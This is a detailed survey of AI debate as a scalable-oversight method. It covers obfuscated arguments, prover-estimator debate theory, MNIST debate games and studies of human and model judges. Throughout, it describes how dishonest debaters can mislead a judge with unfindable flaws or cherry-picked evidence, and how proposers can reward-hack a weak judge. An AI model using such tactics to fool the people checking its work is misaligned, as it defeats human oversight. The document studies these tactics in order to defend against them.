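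One commenter suggested debating whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that an approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. The same commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes said nobody had tested this systematically. So there is fairly good evidence that obfuscated arguments are easy to make, but the evidence that a capable critic couldn't find the flaws comes mostly from the people who wrote the arguments.

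### A composite number with no factor to show

Factoring is a clearer case, because decades of work on cryptography suggest that the flaw is hard to find. A computer can show that a number is composite (has smaller factors) without finding any of those factors. For example, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2<sup>8632</sup> by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 must be composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 89 and 97. Refined versions of this test work quickly even on numbers too long for anyone to factor.

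Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dishonest proposer can use this gap. The proposer claims that a huge composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into *q* intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic runs a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is. If it guesses, the proposer divides the chosen interval into *q* smaller ones, and the critic has to guess again. With ten intervals each time and a 600-digit number, the critic must make about 300 guesses in a row to reach a single candidate factor.

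The proposer doesn't know where the factors are either. It can make the false claim without knowing which part is false, so searching its reasoning for hidden knowledge of the flaw wouldn't help.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but don't think it would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater can give a proof that the test works, and may persuade the judge that errors in such a proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. If nobody finds an error, that counts in the proof's favour. But the dishonest debater can answer that the proof must also contain an error that nobody can locate. In a physics debate, the judge may have no way to tell which side's excuse is better.

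The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano had used cross-examination to extend that result to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. For debaters limited to polynomial time, they concluded that people can trust only answers to questions in MA, a version of NP in which the judge may use random numbers. A commenter proposed that both sides write out their full arguments at the start and then quote passages from each other's. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how one would run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate, described in the previous section, has the same limit.

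### Probabilities instead of a named flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that debates about long arguments stay short and the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The proposer (the "prover") still splits the claim into subclaims, but the critic (the "estimator") only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The proposer then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

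1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic gives a probability for "yes". A random draw then comes out "yes" with that probability, and the proposer gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
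4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, and works out whether the current claim would then be true. The proposer gains if the result differs from the critic's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
5. The proposer chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new current claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
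6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the critic gave a claim a 90% probability of being true and the proposer said this was too low. The proposer gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the claim turns out to be true and loses 0.9 if it turns out to be false. The protocol multiplies this gain or loss by a stake that grows each round, and the critic's reward is the negative of the proposer's.

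In the factoring debate with ten intervals, the critic has run the test, so it gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. Suppose for simplicity that the intervals stop at the square root of the number and exactly one contains a factor. The critic gives each of the ten claims 90% and adds that exactly one is false. If it treated the claims as independent instead, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true, which would contradict the 0% it gave to the number being prime. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem in the human debates. An honest debater might know that two claims couldn't both be true without knowing which was false, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters make their answer to one question depend on the answer to another.

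The proposer must now choose an interval and say whether the critic's 90% is too low or too high. For nine of the intervals the correct figure is 100%, so the critic is off by only 0.1. If the proposer chooses at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

If the proposer splits its interval into ten again, each smaller interval has a 1% chance of containing the factor, because the larger one had a 10% chance. The critic therefore gives each smaller interval 99%. It is off by 0.01 in almost every case, and the proposer's average gain is still zero. To do better, the proposer would need some idea of where the factor is, and a critic with the same knowledge could use it to set its probabilities.

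The general proof starts with a critic that assigns equal probability to every possible combination of answers. If the proposer can predict which of the critic's estimates are too high or too low, the critic adjusts them to remove that pattern. This repeats until the proposer can't tell the critic's probabilities from the truth, on average, by more than a small margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice, so the procedure "cannot be run". The proof shows that a good critic of moderate size exists, and training has to find one by other means.

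### How errors grow from subclaims to claims

An honest proposer must also be able to win, even against a critic that gives false probabilities. But depending on the argument, the critic may be able to spread a large error about the main claim over many subclaims, so that each estimate is only slightly wrong.

An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors in the probabilities of its subclaims grow by at most a factor of *ρ* in the main claim. If the critic's probability for every subclaim is within *ε* of the truth, the probability those probabilities imply for the main claim must be within *ρ* × *ε* of the truth.

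Suppose a claim that a drug works rests on 20 sound studies, and the claim stands as long as at least 16 of them are sound. To make it fail, the critic has to suggest that five or more studies are unsound. If it gives each study a 10% chance of being unsound, the expected number of unsound studies is two, so the chance of five or more is at most 40%. An error of 0.1 per study becomes an error of at most 0.4 about the drug, and *ρ* is 4. If the claim needed all 20 studies to be sound, the critic could say that exactly one is unsound, without knowing which. It would be wrong by only 0.05 on each study but completely wrong about the drug, so *ρ* would be 20. Researchers who combine many studies in a meta-analysis often check for this kind of weakness by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

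The protocol multiplies the stake by *ρ* in each round, which exactly offsets the fastest rate at which the critic can shrink its error. The table follows the drug debate through two levels, assuming that each study rests on 20 pieces of evidence under the same rule. In this example, the drug works, the proposer is honest, and the critic falsely puts the drug's chance of working at only 60%.

| Stage | Critic's estimate | Stake | Proposer's average reward |
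|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | Drug works: 60% | 1/64 | 0.0094 |
| Split into studies | Each study: 90% | 1/16 | 0 |
| Split into evidence | Each piece: 97.5% | 1/4 | 0 |
| Judge checks one piece | Correct figure: 100% | 1 | 0.0250 |

In the middle two rounds the critic's estimates are consistent, so the proposer earns nothing. By the last round the critic's error has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.025, but the stake has grown by a factor of 64. The proposer earns 0.034 in total, compared with 1/64, or about 0.016, if the critic had honestly given the drug 100%. The critic's false estimates reduced its loss slightly at the start but increased it by more at the end. If the critic had switched to honest estimates in one of the middle rounds, they would have contradicted its earlier ones, and the proposer would have earned its reward there.

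The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability and main theorem. The earlier definition required *ρ* to be less than 1, so that errors shrank as they passed from subclaims to the claims they support. That can't hold when the critic is free to say how subclaims depend on one another. For example, if the critic gives a 10% chance that all 20 studies are unsound and a 90% chance that all are sound, it is wrong by 0.1 on each study and by 0.1 on the drug, so the error doesn't shrink. In the corrected version, *ρ* can be greater than 1, and a larger *ρ* means a smaller reward for honesty.

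### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Let *d* be the number of levels, *n* the length of the question in bits and *q* the number of subclaims in each split. The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the argument is *ρ*-stable and the proposer can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, an honest proposer earns at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, however powerful the critic is.
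- **Soundness:** for any proposer, there is a critic that keeps its average reward to at most *a*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *a* is the share of questions it answers correctly and *η* is a margin of error.

The conditions for completeness may fail on a small share of questions. Soundness doesn't depend on those conditions, so a dishonest proposer gains nothing by using an unstable argument or subclaims that nobody can answer.

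The bound on the critic's size grows in proportion to *n*, *d*<sup>2</sup> and 1/*η*<sup>2</sup>, and each of the critic's steps may involve a call to the proposer. The bound also grows exponentially with *q*, because the critic has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is at least 4<sup>*q*</sup>, which is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for the 20 studies in the drug example. Splitting each claim into fewer subclaims keeps the factor smaller, but a long argument then needs more levels.

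Each level reduces the reward for honesty. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, an honest proposer is guaranteed a reward of 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or 1/4,096. A proposer that answers 80% of questions correctly can get up to four-fifths of that, plus *η*. The theorem therefore guarantees the honest proposer a higher reward only if *η* is a small fraction of 1/4,096. Compared with a game where the reward for honesty is 1, *η* has to be 4,096 times smaller, and the bound on the critic's size rises by the square of that, about 17 million. Another level would multiply the bound by 16. These figures come from the theorem's formula, not from measurements of any system. A trained critic might do well at a far smaller size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

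Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that knowing the honest reward beforehand helps developers tell whether training has worked, because the proposer's average reward falls below the known threshold if the proposer can't support its answers. But the average has to be precise. In the factoring example, the last reward averages zero but varies by about 0.1 from one debate to the next. With that much variation, developers would need about 170,000 debates to reduce the uncertainty in the average to 1/4,096, and several times more to be confident that the average was above zero.

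Random checks are a serious alternative to debate for robust arguments. If the claim about the drug is false, at least five of the 20 studies must be unsound, so a judge who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking an unsound one. Over five such levels, the judge has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of reaching a false statement. Barnes and Christiano argued in 2020 that people can trust an argument only if random checks could find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it is wrong only when it has many flaws. Prover-estimator debate keeps rewards for dishonesty low without anyone first checking that the proposer's argument is of this kind.

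### Correct arguments that lose

Stability excludes many correct arguments. Every step in a mathematical proof has to be right, so a proof split into 20 parts at each level has *ρ* = 20. Suppose the developers set the stakes for *ρ* = 4 and an honest proposer offers such a proof with five levels. The critic claims that the theorem is false and that exactly one of the 20 parts contains the error, with each part equally likely. The critic's probabilities are off by 1/20 at the first level, 1/400 at the second, and only 1 in 3.2 million by the fifth. The proposer's reward is also 1 in 3.2 million, hardly better than a dishonest proposer's. If the developers raised *ρ* to 20 instead, the honest proposer's reward would be 1 in 64 million.

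Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where Barnes praised the technical work but thought the paper's title was misleading. In Barnes's view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The problem in those examples was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same, and a protocol that withholds reward from both doesn't do that. Barnes was commenting on the older definition, which excluded any argument whose errors add up. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but under it they become useless beyond a few levels, so most of the objection still applies.

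Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. Alternatively, a better protocol might recognise when the debaters could locate any flaw that existed. They could do so in a proof that a primality test works, for example, because a mathematician can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. Irving agreed and said that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation.

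A proposer can make a fragile argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this always works if each fact that a person has to judge is decided by a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence. In the software example, the proposer could supply many tests, so that the code is still likely to be correct even if the critic doubts each test. A proposer who submits one giant function, probably full of bugs that nobody can locate, has no such evidence, and the critic can give the proposer's claims low probabilities without naming a bug.

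The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If 20 drug studies all relied on the same faulty blood test, they would all be wrong, and the majority vote would confirm a false conclusion. Without stability, honest proposers go unrewarded, which on its own makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. But when developers rely on voting to get stability, the protocol is safe only if the evidence is independent, and someone has to establish that from outside the debate.

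The guarantee also depends on the critic knowing roughly what the proposer knows, so it fails against a stronger or very different proposer. When a commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't, Irving answered that the two should be the same or similar models and that the critic should be able to see the proposer's thoughts or context. The second requirement is a problem for the LessWrong author, who would hide the proposer's chain of thought. Using one network for both roles would give the critic the same general knowledge, but not what the proposer learned while working on the task.

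Another commenter pointed out that if the judge is biased, the proposer can make the critic lose whatever it does. Suppose people always rate unpleasant claims as improbable. The proposer can word its subclaims so that the critic must either disagree with the judge in the last round or contradict its own earlier estimates. Irving called systematic human error a big issue and gave the example of using AI to do safety research, where people tend to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

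### From theory to training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer general advice to developers, whom they don't expect to copy their rules exactly. They recommend giving the two models unequal roles and asking them for explicit probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so developers could have both models read an argument step by step, ask after each step whether the claim seems true, and compare the models' probabilities for "yes". Sampling several answers from each model and counting them would give a similar estimate. The researchers' third recommendation, to update the critic several times for each update of the proposer, follows from the leader-follower equilibrium discussed earlier.

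This advice only partly supports the plain form of asymmetric debate. A critic that can only attack has to name a flaw, which it can't do in an obfuscated argument. Letting it say "there is probably a flaw here, but I don't know where" is useful only if the rewards penalise saying so about every answer. The consistency checks provide that penalty for stable arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first complete test of the method. They used questions about passages several thousand words long and started the proposer and critic from the same one-billion-parameter model. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the debates. They updated the critic in every round of training and the proposer in every fifth.

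Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the eight-billion version needed 200 gigabytes of memory and four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic answered close to 50% each time.

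Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, and isn't merely a matter of scale. Models that can't split a claim sensibly don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the researchers themselves list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also trained the critic directly on the larger models' answers to the subclaims, whereas in the protocol the judge answers only the last subclaim. This change should have helped the critic, but it still failed to improve, which suggests that estimating such probabilities is hard for small models even with good feedback.

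The experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws, so it doesn't show whether the protocol protects against obfuscation. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. They propose to check first that the judge's answers are consistent, then to train the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate, and to test obfuscated arguments only after joint training is stable.

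## Testing the hierarchy on handwritten digits

Theorems about optimal play are hard to test on realistic tasks because nobody can work out, for example, the best possible attack on a pull request. In a small enough game, though, a computer can search for the best moves. Two experiments, from 2018 and 2026, use such a game, in which the debaters see a whole handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and the judge sees only the fragments they reveal.

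### Six pixels and a lie

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters with an advantage over the judge, but most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people. They therefore gave the debaters more information rather than more intelligence. Their judge was a small image-recognition network trained on images with six visible pixels, chosen at random from those that weren't black. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. They didn't train either judge further once the debates began.

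In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six (or four). The judge then compared its scores for those two digits, ignoring the other eight, and the player whose digit scored higher won. The players chose their moves by tree search rather than with trained networks. Before each move, the search simulated 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would score the final set of pixels.

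The table shows how often the honest player won, with and without a rule that the liar must commit to one false digit at the start.

| Pixels | First to move | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

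The judge reaches the right verdict when the honest debater wins, so debate with commitment raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Without commitment, the liar wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is any wrong one, so the liar can decide late which lie to tell. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the liar reveals a pixel that would also fit a 7 or a 9. If the honest player's next pixel rules out the 7, the liar works towards the 9, and if it rules out the 9, the liar works towards the 7. A liar who has committed to the 7 loses once the honest player rules it out. The honest player can therefore use a different defence against each lie when the liar commits, but needs a single defence that works against all of them when it doesn't.

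The commitment rule still let the liar pick its best lie. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, the best of nine results could partly reflect luck, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rates were slightly lower, at 87.7% and 83.8%.

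The player who moves second has an advantage in every pair of rows in the table, about 14 to 17 percentage points without commitment but only about 3 with it. Irving and colleagues explain this by strategy stealing. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, not their order. If the first player had a winning strategy, the second player could use it too, by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel and making the move the strategy gives for the earlier ones. The final set would be the same as if the second player had moved first. The second player can also use the latest pixel when that helps, so it should do at least as well as the first.

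Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The researchers attribute this to the rule against revealing black pixels. An 8 has strokes in places where a 5 has none, and the quickest refutation would be to show that one of those places is empty, which the rule forbids.

### Thirty-six regions and one proposer

The 2018 game is symmetric, since both players name a digit. The LessWrong post *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* describes a version meant to be closer to the complexity formulas. Only the proposer names a digit, and the critic tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. Each image is divided into 36 square regions. The judge sees four of them, and the rest are black. The judge is again a network trained on random selections and then left unchanged.

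Let *J*(*c*, *M*) be the probability that the judge gives to digit *c* after seeing the set of regions *M*. "Arg max<sub>*c*</sub>" means the digit *c* that makes the following expression largest. The proposer chooses its digit by one of these rules:

- **Consultancy**, which stands for NP: arg max<sub>*c*</sub> max<sub>*M*</sub> *J*(*c*, *M*). The proposer picks all four regions.
- **Two turns**, for sigma-2P: arg max<sub>*c*</sub> max<sub>*A*</sub> min<sub>*B*</sub> *J*(*c*, *A* ∪ *B*). The proposer picks two regions, *A*, and the critic then picks two others, *B*.
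- **Four turns**, for sigma-4P: arg max<sub>*c*</sub> max<sub>*a*<sub>1</sub></sub> min<sub>*b*<sub>1</sub></sub> max<sub>*a*<sub>2</sub></sub> min<sub>*b*<sub>2</sub></sub> *J*(*c*, {*a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>}). They alternate, one region at a time.

There are 58,905 ways to choose four regions out of 36, and about 1.4 million ways to choose them in order, so a computer can try every line of play for every digit.

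The author evaluates the proposer's digit, not the judge's verdict, because the judge and the critic have no role after training. The digit and the verdict can differ. Suppose the image shows a 3. If the proposer proposes 3, the critic reveals regions that lead the judge to assign 35% to 3 and 45% to 8. If it proposes 8, the critic can lower the judge's probability for 8 to 30%. The proposer scores higher with 3, the correct digit, even though the judge's verdict in that debate is 8. As in the earlier worked example, only the order of the scores matters.

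Gold accuracy is the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier that sees the whole image. The agenda's summary says that debate "recovers ~95% of gold accuracy versus ~90% for consultancy". This could mean that the proposer was right 95% of the time, or that it reached 95% of whatever the unrestricted classifier achieved. The author's detailed results settle the question:

| How the digit is chosen | Correct |
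|---|---|
| Unrestricted classifier | 99.08% |
| Judge's choice, best regions for the classifier's digit | 99.07% |
| Four-turn debate | 94.98% |
| Two-turn debate | 94.84% |
| Consultancy | 89.80% |
| Judge's choice, random regions | 59.33% |

The summary's figures are plain accuracies. As shares of gold accuracy they would be about 96% and 91%. The second row shows that four well-chosen regions are nearly always enough for the judge. Consultancy fails because the proposer instead searches all 58,905 selections for the one that makes the judge most confident in any answer, and sometimes that is an odd selection that makes a 4 look exactly like a 9. In a debate the proposer controls only half of the selection, and the critic can add a region that doesn't fit the false digit. This cuts the error rate from about 10% to about 5%.

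The extra pair of turns added 0.14 percentage points, or 14 images on MNIST's usual test set of 10,000. The experiment supports having a critic, but gives almost no evidence that four turns do better than two. It is a weak test of the number of turns because the judge sees four regions in every version. More turns only divide the same evidence more finely, whereas in the theory each turn adds a new message.

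These figures aren't comparable with the 88.9% from 2018, which measured the judge's verdicts in a game with different rules and much smaller fragments. The earlier experiment also had no consultancy baseline, so it showed that debate beats random evidence but not that it beats a single persuasive model.

### How much the critic contributed

A later LessWrong post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, repeats the comparison and adds a simpler alternative. The proposer averages the judge's probabilities over all 58,905 selections and names the digit with the highest average, rather than searching for persuasive regions. The post also tests Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). It repeats the tests on a "whitened" version of each dataset, with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed. The table shows how often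 the proposer's answer was correct.

| Images | Consultancy | Average of all selections | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.44% | 93.53% | 95.25% | 95.30% |
| MNIST, whitened | 71.95% | 94.73% | 93.00% | 93.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.59% | 79.41% | 79.50% | 79.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 50.62% | 72.50% | 73.30% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.86% | 49.09% | 47.84% | 47.83% |
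| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.53% | 44.35% | 40.34% | 40.33% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by up to 23 points. But simple averaging, with no critic, achieves most of the same improvement and beats debate on three of the sets.

The experimenters also varied the players' strength. A weakened player picks at random from its best *k* moves instead of always taking the best one. The largest *k* makes every selection equally likely, which gives the averaging method. As the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.4% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 72.0% on the whitened version. Accuracy stayed roughly level in debates between two equally strong players. When each method used its best strength, debate led by less than 3 percentage points on every dataset.

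The post concludes that the critic acts mainly as a regulariser, keeping the proposer away from the rare selections that fool the judge. On this reading, debate wins here without the extra power that the complexity classes describe, but it is still useful because it reduces reward hacking. Averaging is also unlikely to replace a critic on most real tasks. Random parts of a digit are informative, but the post points out that random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it.

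### Training the judge

If the critic's advantage comes from a judge that is easy to fool, that advantage should shrink as the judge improves. The researchers tested this by training new judges on the debates, with the true label as feedback. These judges also saw the proposer's answer. With these judges, the proposer was right on MNIST 94.4% of the time under consultancy, 93.4% in two-turn debate and 88.9% in four-turn debate. Across the image sets they tried, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy.

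The drop from two turns to four is the opposite of what the hierarchy would suggest, and the follow-up offers no clear explanation. The limited search may be partly responsible. Because the judge kept changing, the players could examine only 1,296 lines of play per image. A consultant could choose the best of 1,296 complete selections, but a proposer in a four-turn debate considered only six regions at each of its moves. Search size mattered in a related run on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where cutting the consultant's search from 1,296 selections to 324 lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 73.6%.

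In 2018, Irving and colleagues decided against training the judge and debaters together. They argued that this would be a particularly bad test of debate because it assumes that someone knows the truth during the game. The follow-up argues for training them together on the grounds that the theory assumes a judge with limited computing power but no exploitable bias, so an advantage that disappears with a better judge doesn't come from the mechanism in the theorems. Both arguments are sound. A trained judge is the right test of the complexity argument, while a fixed judge with weaknesses is closer to what a developer would have on tasks without known answers.

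The experimenters also used these runs to test whether the critic should have to name an answer. In the asymmetric version it doesn't, so against an honest proposer it can raise doubts without defending an alternative, like the uncommitted liar of 2018. They tried two other rules, under which the critic names a digit either right after the proposer or at the very end. In two-turn debates the proposer was right about 94% of the time under both rules, less than a percentage point more often than with a critic that named no digit. Under the first rule, when the judge couldn't see the answers, both players often named the same digit and then had no reason to reveal anything useful. The judge's own accuracy fell to 58%, about the same as with random regions.

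One failed design is more worrying for asymmetric debate because it used the kind of verdict the protocol calls for. The experimenters trained judges to say only whether the proposer's answer was correct. In ten of 13 runs the proposer ended up no better than chance, at about 10%, and the best run reached 20%, even though the judge's errors kept falling during training. A likely reason is that a judge who sees mostly false answers can do well by rejecting everything, so the proposer gains nothing by answering correctly. The experimenters' remedy is to have the judge give a probability for every possible answer. That is easy with ten digits, but they don't know how to do it for the free-form questions that asymmetric debate is supposed to handle.

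A trained judge's high accuracy can also be misleading. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example in which a judge can classify perfectly from uninformative features, because it receives features from both debaters.

The follow-up offers some evidence of this. When its judges couldn't see the proposer's answer, hiding which player had revealed each region lowered their accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% with two turns, and from 85.2% to 73.7% with four. The judges had therefore learned to rely partly on the players' roles, perhaps just to work out which digit the proposer had picked.

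### Evidence that cannot lie

In both experiments a player can choose fragments that mislead, but it can't misreport what they contain. Irving and colleagues regard this as essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. This restriction also makes the critic's task unusually safe. Every move reveals a true fact, so there is no direct counterpart to the false alarm in the earlier worked example, which claimed a serious error that didn't exist.

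The judge may not need to see every fact, though. In their game with photographs of cats and dogs, each player can make any claim about the picture but reveal only one pixel. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal it and win, so a player who leaves it hidden effectively accepts the claim. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds a similar formal model based on the digit game, with a judge who can verify any one basic feature of the world per debate. Many real disputes have no such feature to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the first digit results promising, but asks whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying where statements are hard to fact-check.

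The players' skill is also artificial, because they search with full access to the judge and training could not improve their play. A trained critic would miss some of the regions that expose a false digit, and a trained consultant would miss some of the selections that fool the judge, so the gap between debate and consultancy could be larger or smaller with trained players. Neither experiment can show whether training would reach this level of play.

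The judge's handicap also differs from the one in the theorems, where the judge could in principle work out the answer but lacks the time. In this experiment the judge lacks information, and even with unlimited computing power it would see only four regions. The follow-up suggests that arguments help most when the judge is limited by computation, because they let it use work that the debaters have already done. The follow-up also tested a minimal form of argument, in which the players could attach a one-bit signal to each region they revealed. The signals changed the judge's accuracy by about a percentage point at most, and the players used them mainly to repeat the proposer's answer, which the judge could already see.

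## Does the truthful side win? Studies with human and model judges

The digit games use pixels in place of arguments and a search program in place of debaters. In most other debate experiments, people or language models argue in ordinary language about questions with known answers, and researchers count how often a judge picks the right answer. These studies don't train the debaters on the verdicts, so they test how well a judge can use a debate but not what the models would learn from being trained through debate.

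Three claims are easy to confuse: that judges are more accurate with debate, that honest debaters beat dishonest ones, and that training on debate makes models honest. Suppose a judge gets 85% of questions right alone and 79% after hearing a debate on each. The honest side won 79% of the debates, but the debates made the judge less accurate.

### Stories the judge has not read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, with people as both debaters and judges. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

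Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and practised debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer to a hard question about the story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software certified as verbatim. The two debaters together could therefore show the judge at most 1.8% of the story per round.

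After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. An extra round raised the score if, for example, it increased *p* from 80% to 83%. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story.

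Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers began the consultancies four months after the debates, so any extra practice the judges had by then would have favoured consultancy.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, judges should become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy.

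*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from language models by selecting their arguments. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model without access to the story picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument. The test sets had 400 questions for model judges and 153 for human judges. After a trial, the researchers kept 21 of 30 human judges, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The table shows how often judges were right.

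| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The human result comes close to what people achieve by reading the story, and it is the strongest result in favour of debate so far. But it depends on verified quotations. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. As in the digit games, debaters could choose misleading evidence but couldn't forge it. A coding agent's command log could serve the same purpose, but there may be no equivalent for disputes about whether an experiment is well designed.

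### More persuasive debaters

Training would make debaters more persuasive, so it matters whether persuasive debaters help the judge or mislead it. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. On this scale, a debater with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

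Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The judge became more accurate when copies of a more persuasive model debated each other. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, so the judge became less accurate.

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that the pattern for debate is weaker on other tasks. All five of their debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The researchers call that a mildly negative sign for training, because selection is an easy way to approximate it. But selection is weaker than training, because even a model that picks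 the best of 16 arguments can only use tricks it would already have produced about once in 16 tries, whereas training can make rare tricks common.

### When the judge has the same information

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap, which debaters can close by quoting the right passage. Someone who oversees a stronger AI system will often have an ability gap instead. For example, a reviewer may see the whole pull request but be unable to tell whether it works.

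Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, using 128 two-answer questions from each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden material and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The last combined questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of different strengths judged.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The researchers also compared debate with a judge who answers alone, which is a harder test. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone, but every judge did best when given the article. A developer who can show the judge the evidence should do that instead of relying on debaters to select it.

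On the five tasks with no hidden material, only GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate with debate than alone (*p* = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, possibly because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more able than the judge.

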